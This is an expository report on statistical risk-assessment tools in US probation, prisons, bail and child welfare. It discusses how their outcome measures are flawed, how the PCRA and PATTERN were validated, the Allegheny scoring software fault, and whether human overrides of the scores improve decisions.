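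Rearrest is the usual example of an outcome that imperfectly measures what a score is meant to predict. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and some people who are arrested have committed no crime. Suppose that in each of two districts, 30 percent of people on probation commit a new offense. Police arrest 60 percent of them in the heavily patrolled district and 40 percent in the other, so the rearrest rates are 18 and 12 percent. A score that predicts those rates perfectly will rate people in the first district as 50 percent riskier than people in the second who behave the same way. The score will still pass a calibration check, because the check uses the same arrest data.

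Child welfare records have the same problem. A substantiated report means an investigator found enough evidence to support an allegation, so abuse that leaves no evidence isn't counted. When teachers, nurses and benefit officers see a family every week, more people have a chance to report something. The Allegheny score predicts removal by a judge, which also depends on the court and on whether relatives can take the child.

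Agencies can sometimes test a score against a better outcome than arrests. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges the concern about arrests, and in 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to measure new convictions. Counting convictions would exclude many unfounded arrests, but convictions depend on prosecutors and plea bargains, take longer to appear, and still miss crimes that nobody reports.

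Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, doubt that better engineering can solve such problems. They look at eight applications that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then act on the prediction. They object, among other things, that the measured outcome differs from the one people care about, that an individual's future is hard to predict, and that an official can't tell from even a good prediction which action will help. They put the burden of proof on developers.

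Defenders of these scores reply that officials have to make the decision anyway. Johnson and colleagues give the traditional version of this argument, which is that for most of the twentieth century probation officers relied on unstructured interviews and intuition, and different interviewers could reach very different conclusions about the same person. They add that research favors statistical predictions over clinical ones when an agency validates and administers the tool properly.

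That reply addresses the criticism that the scores predict weakly, since a tool with an AUC of 0.75 may still beat the alternative. It doesn't address the choice of outcome, because the studies that compare officers with formulas usually judge both against the same arrests or convictions. It also doesn't settle how to respond to a high score. A probation officer can respond with drug treatment, and a judge with a longer sentence, and evidence that the score predicts arrest doesn't justify both. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts says the purpose of the PCRA is better supervision, and that it has not fully examined the use of risk tools for other purposes such as sentencing.

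### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail score is meant to estimate what a defendant would do if released, but testers can observe this only for defendants whom judges released. This problem is known as selective labels. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and Pratt (Federal Probation, 2023) used data on about 1.49 million Kentucky jail bookings from 2009 to 2018 to study whether detention deters people from missing court, but their tables give a rearrest outcome for only about 1.11 million. Incomplete records may account for some of the difference, but defendants held until trial could not be rearrested on release, and the main analyses covered only people who spent at least 21 days in the community.

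In an invented example, a strict judge sees 1,000 defendants with the same score and releases 600, and police arrest 90 of those (15 percent) before trial. If the judge had released everyone, the arrest rate could have been anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the other 400 were arrested, to 49 percent, if all of them were. Many testers would report 15 percent, which is correct only if the jailed defendants would have been arrested at the same rate as those released. They might not have been, because the judge may have jailed defendants who made threats in the courtroom, which the score leaves out.

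Data from a more lenient judge can narrow the range. Suppose the court assigns cases to judges at random, so the second judge sees a similar group of 1,000 defendants. This judge releases 900, and police arrest 162 of them. The rate for everyone must then lie between about 16 and 26 percent. If the lenient judge also releases every type of defendant whom the strict judge would, the 300 extra releases account for 72 extra arrests, a rate of 24 percent. The strict judge was therefore detaining people who were riskier than the people that judge released, even though their scores were identical, which is evidence that the judge can improve on the score.

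The method depends on random assignment and on the two judges differing only in how strict they are. It can't measure outcomes for the 100 defendants whom neither judge would release. It also can't show whether the strict judge was right about any particular person, since a rate of 24 percent means that about three-quarters of the extra detainees would not have been arrested. Better modeling can't fill these gaps without assumptions about outcomes that nobody observed.

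This problem affects prison and probation tools less because nearly everyone in the data ends up in the community. A related problem arises if officers watch high-scoring people more closely. The supervision may prevent some crimes and reveal others, so the outcome partly reflects how officers responded to the score.

### The PCRA, from records to officers

*The Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA)* (Lowenkamp, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) reports the tool's original tests. The researchers began with 185,297 people on federal probation or supervised release, the period of supervision that follows prison. Only 103,071 had the criminal histories and other information needed for the analysis. Those left out were mostly immigrants without a Social Security number and people whose cases were too new. The researchers were confident that these exclusions did not affect the results, but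 the results provide little evidence about immigrants without a Social Security number.

The researchers randomly split the remaining cases into 51,428 for building the tool and 51,643 for testing it. They ran a regression on the first group to find which facts in the case records were associated with a new arrest during roughly the first six months of supervision. They kept fifteen items, covering criminal history, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social ties, and attitudes. Each item can add one point, except age, which can add two, and prior arrests, which can add three, so scores run from 0 to 18. These simple weights discard some information, but the researchers preferred them because anyone can follow the arithmetic and because earlier work suggested that they hold up better across times and samples. The researchers then set the cutoffs for four risk categories by inspecting the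 data, and checked alternatives statistically.

The AUC was 0.71 in both halves, so the formula predicted equally well for people whose data were not used to build it. The AUC was 0.73 on 193,586 later case-plan periods and 0.78 for people followed for three to four years. But for people sentenced to probation, rather than those leaving prison, it was only 0.64 in the test half.

The rearrest rate in a category also depended on the length of follow-up. In the low/moderate category, 13 percent of people had a new arrest in the first six months or so, and 42 percent did over three to four years. An officer who learns that someone is "low/moderate" needs to know which period the label covers.

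So far the researchers had computed every score from the case-tracking system, but in practice an officer interviews the person and rates matters such as motivation to change. So they ran a prospective test in which officers assessed 356 people and the researchers followed each of them for more than a year. The AUC of 0.756 is encouraging, but the sample is small. If a fifth of those people had a new arrest, for example, the margin of error would run from about 0.69 to 0.83, too wide to show whether officers' ratings predict better or worse than the old records.

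For the reliability test, trained officers from three districts scored case vignettes. Each vignette was based on a real case and contained a presentence report, a criminal history and a filmed interview with actors. The results cover four vignettes, each scored by between 25 and 31 officers.

| Vignette | Average score | Standard deviation | Same risk category | Agreement on items | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
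| 1 | 15.1 | 1.07 | 96% | 87% | 26 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 0.71 | 96% | 90% | 25 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 1.04 | 87% | 87% | 31 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 100% | 98% | 30 |

Lowenkamp and colleagues took this as evidence of reliable scoring, but they reported only percent agreement, not kappa or an intraclass correlation. The result is also hard to generalize because three of the four vignettes scored 13 or more and the fourth scored close to zero, while the average person in the construction sample scored about 6.5. The test therefore didn't measure how well officers agree about people in the middle of the scale.

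A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.98 with all four vignettes and about 0.58 without the fourth, although the officers' scores on the other three are the same. The fourth case is so unlike the rest that it inflates the variance between cases, which raises the correlation. A more informative test would draw its vignettes from an ordinary caseload, with extra cases near each cut-off.

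Every officer also watched the same interview in the vignettes. On the job, two officers may ask different questions and get different answers, so agreement could be lower. The courts require officers to recertify every two years to keep scoring consistent.

Much larger tests followed once officers were using the tool. In 2015 Lowenkamp, Holsinger and Cohen analyzed officers' assessments of 113,281 people and found AUCs between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the group, the outcome and the follow-up period. According to the Administrative Office's compendium, outside researchers at Abt Associates then found that the PCRA predicted about as well as comparable instruments. It did well for common offenses such as drug, violent and property crimes, and less well for rarer ones such as immigration offenses.

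The categories kept the same order when scoring moved from records to officers, but their rates were less consistent. The rates can be compared because the 2012 article gives the share of people in each category who had no new arrest within 12 months.

| Category | New arrest within 12 months, scores from records | New arrest within 12 months, officers' assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 4% |
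| Low/moderate | 14% | 12% |
| Moderate | 34% | 23% |
| High | 54% | 35% |

The share of people in the high category who had a new arrest within a year fell from more than half in the first analysis to about a third in the second. The two analyses may have counted arrests differently, and officers may have placed different kinds of people in the top categories, so the gap doesn't prove a mistake. But an officer who had learned the first figures would have greatly overestimated the risk of a new arrest, and the AUC did not reveal the problem.

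Researchers also tested whether to add 15 items that officers had been rating but that did not count toward the score. The items improved prediction so little that the researchers advised against adding them. In early 2017, PCRA 2.0 added a separate assessment of the risk of violence, after officers had often overridden the original score for people with violent histories. The courts began using this assessment before it had been validated on officers' own assessments, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts still listed as future work in March 2018.

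Cohen (2018) noted that few studies had tested how well the PCRA predicts reoffending by people convicted of sex offenses, and so examined about 5,300 convicted people. Lloyd, Stone and Coulter reported in Federal Probation (2024) that regular reassessments with another instrument improve on the PCRA's predictions in certain cases.

### PATTERN and its corrected errors

The Justice Department had to produce PATTERN by a deadline set by Congress and began using it in January 2020. A year later, the first official review found discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified some of its items. The reviewers found these by checking the underlying data and program files. A high AUC would not have revealed them, because a score can rank thousands of people well while giving some of them the wrong points.

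The Bureau of Prisons first fixed typing errors in the scoring forms but kept the old weights. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how consultants and the bureau's researchers then rebuilt the tool with corrected data. The National Institute of Justice reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the new version, PATTERN 1.3, which the department adopted in April 2022. Until then, prisoners' eligibility for extra credit had depended for more than two years on a tool whose weights came from faulty data.

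In the 2024 review, one mismatch remained between the developers' scoring rules and the bureau's. The developers gave credit for high-school equivalency classes only to prisoners who had enrolled, but the bureau also gives it to those on a waiting list. The difference is worth three points in the women's general version. Staff who apply the bureau's definition consistently can therefore still produce a score that nobody has validated.

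In the 2024 review, arrests rose with each risk category, but men of different races with the same score had different outcomes. Compared with white men with the same general score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to have a new arrest or return to custody, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Compared with white men with the same violence score, Black men were 4.9 points more likely to have a violent arrest.

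The error rates also differ between Black and white men. Among men who did not reoffend by the tool's definition, the general version had flagged 41 percent of Black men and 19 percent of white men. Among those who did reoffend, it missed 23 percent of Black men and 37 percent of white men. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable when two groups reoffend at different rates, because an imperfect score can't then give both groups the same share of correct flags and the same rates of both kinds of error. That doesn't make the gap in predicted rates for people with identical scores unavoidable, however, and the National Institute of Justice calls that gap its leading concern about the tool. The department had already moved the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the effect on who gets extra credit but didn't change what a score means for each group.

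It is hard to say how much of the disparity comes from PATTERN's items and how much from differences in who gets arrested. If a score overestimates rearrest for Black men, it would overestimate their offending by more if police are quicker to arrest them, and by less if their crimes more often go unsolved.

Outside scrutiny has been limited. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn published the first external validation, *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (2023), but Labrecque and Hester are also the consultants who carry out the official reviews.

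Those reviews have not yet tested PATTERN as staff use it. Everyone in the 2024 review left prison before January 2020, so the researchers calculated the prisoners' scores afterward from old records, as the PCRA's developers had done at first. The next review was to include the first prisoners whom staff had scored before release, although the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed arrest patterns enough to make the results harder to interpret. In January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons still listed the August 2024 document as the newest review of PATTERN, although the law requires a new validation every year.

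## How often do reviewers notice that a score is wrong?

Even a well-validated score can be miscalculated once software runs it on live data. This happened with the Allegheny hotline tool, so researchers could study how reviewers responded to miscalculated scores in real cases. Screeners often made the decision the correct score would have supported, although they didn't know about the fault. The county fixed it in February 2019, two and a half years after launch.

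### A software fault in Allegheny County

When a call came in, the software queried the county's databases for the family's records. A fault made some queries return zero instead of the true number, so the model could treat a parent with five earlier referrals as having none. The screener saw only the score, but could find the correct records in a separate system.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown on screen with the scores the model gave when rerun on corrected records. The study excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families with an open investigation, because screeners had no choice about those. That left 11,802 calls from August 2016 to December 2017.

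Errors were very common, but most were small. The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published counts for 10,946 calls in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022). Only 22 percent of the scores were exactly right, while 53 percent were too low and 24 percent too high.

The fault had its largest practical effect on the mandatory flag for removal scores of 18 or more, which only a supervisor could override. In the later paper's data, 2,849 calls should have had the flag, but 1,958 of them appeared without it. Another 41 calls had the flag when they should not have.

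Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been about the same. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, and for 15 percent of the other investigated families. Investigators don't see the score, so their findings are some evidence that the screeners chose well.

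Screeners still dismissed about 40 percent of the underestimated calls in that band. Some of those dismissals may have been right, since a higher score doesn't always call for an investigation.

### Noticing an error or ignoring the score

These results could have come from screeners who noticed the errors or from screeners who ignored the score. Someone who reads only the family's records will tend to agree with the score that the model correctly computes from them, whatever score is on the screen.

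The calls that should have had a mandatory flag help separate these explanations. The table's first three rows show how often three imaginary screeners would investigate such calls, and the last row gives the real rates from Fogliato and colleagues.

| | Before the tool | Flag correctly shown | Flag missing by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Follows the tool | 65% | Higher | Lower |
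| Uses the tool, but notices errors and falls back on own judgment | 65% | Higher | 65% |
| Allegheny screeners | 65% | About 77% | About 77% |

The real screeners don't match any of the three. They investigated more of these calls after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it, and they weren't just following it, because a missing flag made no visible difference. If they had noticed the errors and fallen back on their own judgment, the rate for calls with a missing flag should have stayed near 65 percent, but it didn't.

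Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why it rose. First, most of these calls still had a fairly high displayed score, and only 10 percent were off by more than five points, so screeners often had a warning even without the flag. This can't be the whole explanation, because De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar investigation rate even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Second, the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in every call. They could have made better decisions on the miscalculated calls this way without suspecting that any particular score was wrong.

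The comparison is also weakened because the errors were not random, and no analysis of these data can fully correct for that. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no records, so the errors mostly affected families that had some. The researchers could partly predict the size of an error from other features of the case. Among calls with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score was too low. A lower displayed score should not make an investigation more likely, so these calls were probably more worrying in ways the correct score didn't capture. Among investigated calls, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high if the displayed score was too low.

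The "correct" scores are also slightly uncertain because they are recalculated using later information. Staff sometimes change an adult's recorded role as a case develops, for example when they learn that someone else was the alleged abuser. If an investigation leads to such changes, they could raise a call's recalculated score after the decision and make the screener look more perceptive than he or she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had much less effect than the false zeros.

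A miscalculated score is also easier to catch than a wrong prediction, because the screener can find the missing referrals by opening the records. If the model has complete and correct data but gives a 19 to a family in which no child will come to harm, the records contain no error to find. The Allegheny fault provides no evidence on how often screeners recognize those families.

### Scores that were too high

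Screeners were much less successful with errors in the other direction, when a call showed a mandatory flag by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that screeners investigated 57 percent of these calls, compared with 66 percent of all calls that showed a mandatory flag. The researchers took the difference as a sign that staff were more willing to override a wrong flag. However, there were only about 40 wrong flags, so the true rate for those calls could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent.

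Even a reliable difference would not show that the wrong flags did no harm, because calls with a correct flag really did have higher scores, which gave screeners more reason to investigate them. In the later paper, Fogliato and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between wrongly flagged calls and similar calls with no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged calls, although the result narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. When investigators visited these families, they were less likely to find a reason to offer services or reopen a case. The researchers conclude that the flag may have led staff to make errors of commission. Screeners had to ask a supervisor before dismissing a flagged call, so they may have gone along with some flags they doubted.

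In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found the same imbalance with a different method. They compared 14,475 calls from December 2016 to July 2018 that had the same displayed score. Screeners investigated more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, by 27 percentage points. The gap shrank to 12 points after the researchers accounted for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. When the displayed score was too high, screeners investigated only about 4 points less often.

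For every 100 calls with a score that was too low, screeners chose to investigate about 12 more than they did among similar calls with a correct score. For every 100 with a score that was too high, they chose to investigate about four fewer. These figures are the closest the Allegheny data come to a detection rate, but they measure the net change in decisions, not how many errors screeners noticed. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about dismissing a dangerous call than about making an unnecessary visit.

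Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which court staff had miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offenses, judges gave more lenient sentences when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. A sentencing guideline isn't a risk score, but the comparison suggests that reviewers don't examine every error equally. They may look harder at a number when following it could lead to the mistake they fear most.

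The fault could also have led an auditor who trusted the displayed scores to blame the screeners for a racial gap that the software caused. At the same displayed score, screeners investigated calls about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than calls about white children. But the displayed scores were more often too high for white children, and the gap fell to 0.2 points once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error.

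### Experienced and new screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought the screeners might have coped with the fault because many had worked without a score before 2016 and knew how to interpret the raw records. If so, screeners as a group would get worse at noticing wrong scores as those people left.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this idea on the 76 people who screened calls. Eleven were senior staff who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool arrived. Sixteen were regular staff who had started later, and the other 49 were temporary. The newer regular staff investigated fewer calls overall than senior staff, and their decisions followed the score more closely. For each extra point on the scale, their chance of investigating rose by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior staff.

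Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled the errors. Among calls without a mandatory flag, senior staff investigated those whose score was too low about 14 percentage points more often than those whose score was correct. The difference was 15 points for newer staff and 14 for temporary staff. No group reliably corrected for scores that were too high.

This is evidence that newer staff, not only veterans, can compensate for a bad score. Experience may still matter, because the study could have missed differences of a few points between the three groups. All three also worked in the same office with access to the same records, and newer staff may have learned from senior colleagues how to read those records. The researchers studied only what screeners decided, not whether they were right.

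### Disagreements with the score in Douglas County

The Allegheny data contain decisions but not the reasoning behind them. The best source on reasoning is the study of caseworker meetings in Douglas County by Eiermann and colleagues. The county recorded 52 meetings on video, and 41 of the recordings were usable. Caseworkers first discussed a referral and reached a view. If they had access to the score, they then looked at it before making a final decision.

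The team spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral but paid little attention to scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The team had to choose between investigating a referral and dismissing it, and a middling score didn't support either choice. They paid more attention to very high or low scores, but usually explained away the ones that contradicted their own view.

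Some of these explanations came from misunderstanding the tool. Caseworkers often expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County model didn't use criminal records. One caseworker guessed that a score was low because the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge, which the model would not have counted. Although everyone had attended a three-hour training session, some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score used. A reviewer who doesn't know this can't tell whether a score is wrong or just based on different information.

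The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed a decision, both toward more intervention. In one, the team had planned to dismiss a report of physical abuse because important information was missing. After they saw a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted staff to contact colleagues about a new allegation of sexual abuse involving a family that those colleagues were already looking into.

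Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision across the referrals, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Within the margin of error, the odds of an investigation could be up to about 1.8 times as high when the score was ten points higher. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful.

A team that rarely changes its mind because of a score is partly protected from wrong scores, but it also tends to disregard correct scores that should have changed its mind. Because caseworkers questioned only the scores they disagreed with, they probably would not have challenged a wrong score that supported the view they already held.

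### Experiments with reviewers

Research on automation bias began mostly in settings such as cockpits and medical imaging, where someone can later establish the right answer. In their review, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite pilots who relied on automated cues instead of seeking information themselves. Complex tasks and time pressure can make this worse, while people rely on automation less blindly when they have to answer for their decisions. Studies of forecasting more often find the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Reviewers of risk scores could be prone to either problem, since they have to check records as well as judge a forecast.

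Controlled experiments have produced less favorable results than the Allegheny study. In 2019, Green and Chen asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict the behavior of defendants awaiting trial. According to Cheng and Chouldechova's summary, participants who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They couldn't judge how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves. They also assigned higher risk to Black defendants than to white ones. In Green and Chen's second study, which included lending decisions, participants again couldn't judge the score's accuracy or adjust how much they relied on it.

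One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the score. Fogliato and colleagues cite several experiments on this with mixed results, including a 2021 study with online participants by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton. In Douglas County, caseworkers recorded their judgment first and almost never revised it after seeing the score. Asking for a judgment first may stop people from copying the score, but it can also make them reluctant to change their minds.

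Recent field experiments have the advantage of studying working professionals on real cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 reports to child-protection teams, who could consult a score from 1 to 20 for randomly selected families. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a similar trial with supervisors in Northampton County, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used a technical limit in another large US county, where staff could see the score in morning screening sessions but not in the afternoon.

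These studies compare decisions made with and without a score. Because the researchers did not vary the score's accuracy, the studies cannot show whether staff would notice a wrong score, but they can show whether having a score changes decisions. In Northampton County, access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. A larger trial in Douglas County also found that staff with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. If high scores are the ones that change decisions in child protection, a score that is mistakenly too high will probably do more damage than one that is too low. The Allegheny screeners were also worst at correcting scores that were too high.

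### Why field and laboratory results differ

The most important difference is probably what reviewers know besides the score. An Allegheny screener had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's true history. An online participant can't question the defendant or open a court file, so they may have no way to notice a mistake. If the score already makes good use of everything the participant can see, most changes they make to it will make the prediction worse.

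The two kinds of study also involve different errors. In Allegheny, the software had dropped facts that were available elsewhere, while Green and Chen's participants had to judge how well a working score predicted an uncertain future. A professional might be good at noticing missing facts but no better than a member of the public at judging a prediction. Screeners are also unlikely to notice a small error, such as a 14 that should have been a 15, and an error that small will seldom change the decision.

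Professionals also face consequences that online participants don't. A screener who wrongly dismisses a call may leave a child in danger and have to explain the decision to a supervisor. This could make staff more careful, but it could also explain why they corrected low scores more than high ones. Experience is a weaker explanation, because new and temporary screeners in Allegheny compensated for low scores about as much as senior staff did.

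The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Green and Chen could compare each prediction with a known outcome. In Allegheny, the researchers could see how investigations ended but not what happened to the families that screeners turned away. The results are closer where the studies measured something similar, and in both settings the score had a modest influence on decisions. In a later laboratory study by Green and Chen, a risk score reduced the chance of pretrial detention by an average of 2.4 percent. Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that when two otherwise similar Allegheny calls differed by two to five points on the displayed score, the chance of an investigation differed by about 1.6 to 4 percentage points.

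The software's design may also have affected what screeners noticed, because the Allegheny tool displayed a score without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of those facts might have exposed the fault, because a screener who saw "0 earlier referrals" next to a familiar name would have known something was wrong. But screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, losing the information that helped them compensate for low scores.

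## Do overrides make decisions better?

The Allegheny screeners often compensated for scores that a software fault had lowered, but reviewers also override correctly computed scores. Researchers judge those overrides by comparing the outcomes of people's decisions with the outcomes they would expect if everyone had followed the score. In federal probation and in one city's bail court, overrides made predictions worse on average.

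### Federal probation officers

The PCRA's four risk categories determine how closely officers supervise a person. An officer who thinks the category is wrong can assign a different level if a supervisor approves. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017.

Officers changed the level for 27,480 people, or 10.6 percent, and about 99 percent of the changes were increases. In 45 percent of the changes, officers used a policy that let them raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offense, and they put 93 percent of these people in the highest level. Another 7 percent fell under similar policies for persistent violence, severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. The remaining 48 percent were discretionary, and officers had to justify each one in writing.

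Officers cited substance abuse in a quarter of the discretionary overrides, more often than any other reason. They cited mental health problems in 14 percent, and noncompliance and a violent history in 12 percent each. More than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures. If a drug problem has already added a point to someone's score and the officer then raises the category because of it, the problem counts twice. Officers may have felt the score gave these problems too little weight.

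The table covers only cases in which an officer changed the person's risk level. It shows the share who had a new arrest within two years, grouped by the PCRA's category and by the officer's final level.

| Level | New arrest, by PCRA category | New arrest, by officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% (12,766 people) | 9.7% (175) |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% (9,452) | 7.5% (5,503) |
| Moderate | 27.9% (5,229) | 16.9% (4,801) |
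| High | 18.2% (33) | 16.9% (17,001) |

Arrest rates rose steadily with the PCRA's category, except among the 33 people in the top one. After the overrides, people at the moderate and high levels had the same arrest rate, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Much of that drop came from the sex-offense policy, which put nearly everyone it covered at one level. That left almost no ranking to test, and the AUC for that group was 0.51. The discretionary overrides are a fairer test of officers' own judgment, and they lowered the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.63.

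Closer supervision could have prevented some arrests among the people whom officers moved to a higher risk level, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because 15 percent of the group had a new arrest under either classification. But the two rates had to match, because both classifications cover the same people.

A more useful comparison is with similar people whose level stayed the same. The researchers matched people on their PCRA results, age, race, sex and district. A rough calculation from their regression results suggests that in the low category, about 6.5 percent of those whose level stayed the same had a new arrest, compared with 7.4 percent of those who received a discretionary override. In the low/moderate category, the rates were about 17 and 21 percent. Officers may have picked out people who were slightly riskier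 than their scores indicated. But moving someone from low to low/moderate treats a risk of about 7 percent as if it were 17 percent. Unless the extra supervision prevented a great many arrests, officers raised people's levels by more than the difference in risk justified.

Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which staff lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93. Prediction still got worse for the people affected, so excessive caution isn't the only problem. In McCafferty's study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the decline in prediction was too small to distinguish from chance.

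The federal courts have since changed their policy on sex offenses, and officers must now finish a thorough background investigation before they assign a level. Cohen and colleagues don't recommend banning overrides. Officers also fill in the PCRA, so an officer who can't override a score might change the answers to get the category they want.

### How to compare a bail judge with an algorithm

Bail decisions are harder to study, partly because of the selective-labels problem. Judges may also override a recommendation because they accept more or less risk than the algorithm's designers, which doesn't make the judges worse at predicting. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method that deals with both problems.

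The data cover 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, bail judges there must consider only whether the defendant will miss court or have a new arrest before the case ends. The researchers call either outcome misconduct. The judges receive a report with risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the charge and whether the defendant is homeless. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes.

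The researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 90 percent of defendants, they compare that judge with a rule that releases the 90 percent with the lowest scores. A strict judge who follows the algorithm's ranking will match the algorithm at the same low release rate, so the method doesn't count strictness as a lack of skill.

To find the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers need an estimate for everyone it would release, including people the judges jailed. They can make this estimate because the court assigns judges to shifts almost at random, so judges on the same kind of shift see similar defendants. The researchers take all the defendants at or below a certain score and plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then fit a line through the points for the 62 judges and extend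 it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's value there estimates how often these defendants would miss court or have a new arrest if all of them were released. Many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually doesn't extend far beyond the data.

The estimate is 14.7 percent for the whole group of defendants and 13.8 percent for those the algorithm recommended releasing. Repeating the calculation at other cut-offs gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.

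The effect of a judge's overrides is then the judge's actual misconduct rate minus the algorithm's rate when it releases the same share of defendants. Some judges will look good or bad by luck, especially those with few cases, so the researchers correct for chance before estimating what share of judges do better than the algorithm. They can estimate this share more reliably than they can identify the judges in it.

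### Which judges did better

Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. On average, the defendants they released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Both figures are uncertain, and the margin of error for the share of judges who beat the algorithm ranges from zero to about a fifth.

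A judge can do worse than chance by jailing lower-risk defendants and releasing higher-risk ones. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or had a new arrest. The researchers estimate that the rate would be 14.7 percent if all defendants were released. This implies a rate of about 9 percent for the jailed defendants had they been released, although the plausible range runs from zero to about 20 percent. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the rate among released defendants, but it would raise the number who miss court or have a new arrest from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

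The researchers then divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. They classed judges as less skilled if they estimated at least a 90 percent probability that those judges did worse than the algorithm. All the others counted as more skilled, so that group probably includes some who also did worse. The more skilled group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the less skilled group's was 3.5 points above it. Judges who did poorly in the first half of their cases also tended to do poorly in the second.

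A court could not have identified the more skilled judges from their résumés or override rates. More and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Years of experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor did not predict skill. A background in law enforcement was the only trait that did. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group, although the margin of error was almost as large.

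The judges differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which another defendant on release was arrested again for a homicide or serious violent felony, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The more skilled judges showed no clear change. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the more skilled judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

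The better judges' advantage may come partly from managing risk, not just predicting it. They were less likely to demand money bail and more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, which may reduce misconduct.

The less skilled judges might also have had some other goal. Angelova and colleagues checked this by counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and by weighting each offense by its cost to society. With the weighted measure, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also compared how often each judge released white and nonwhite defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the poor predictions.

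### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges have more aims than bail judges, and the law allows them to weigh punishment and blame as well as the risk of another offense. When Virginia gave judges a risk score for felony sentencing, the score's effects depended heavily on how judges balanced these aims.

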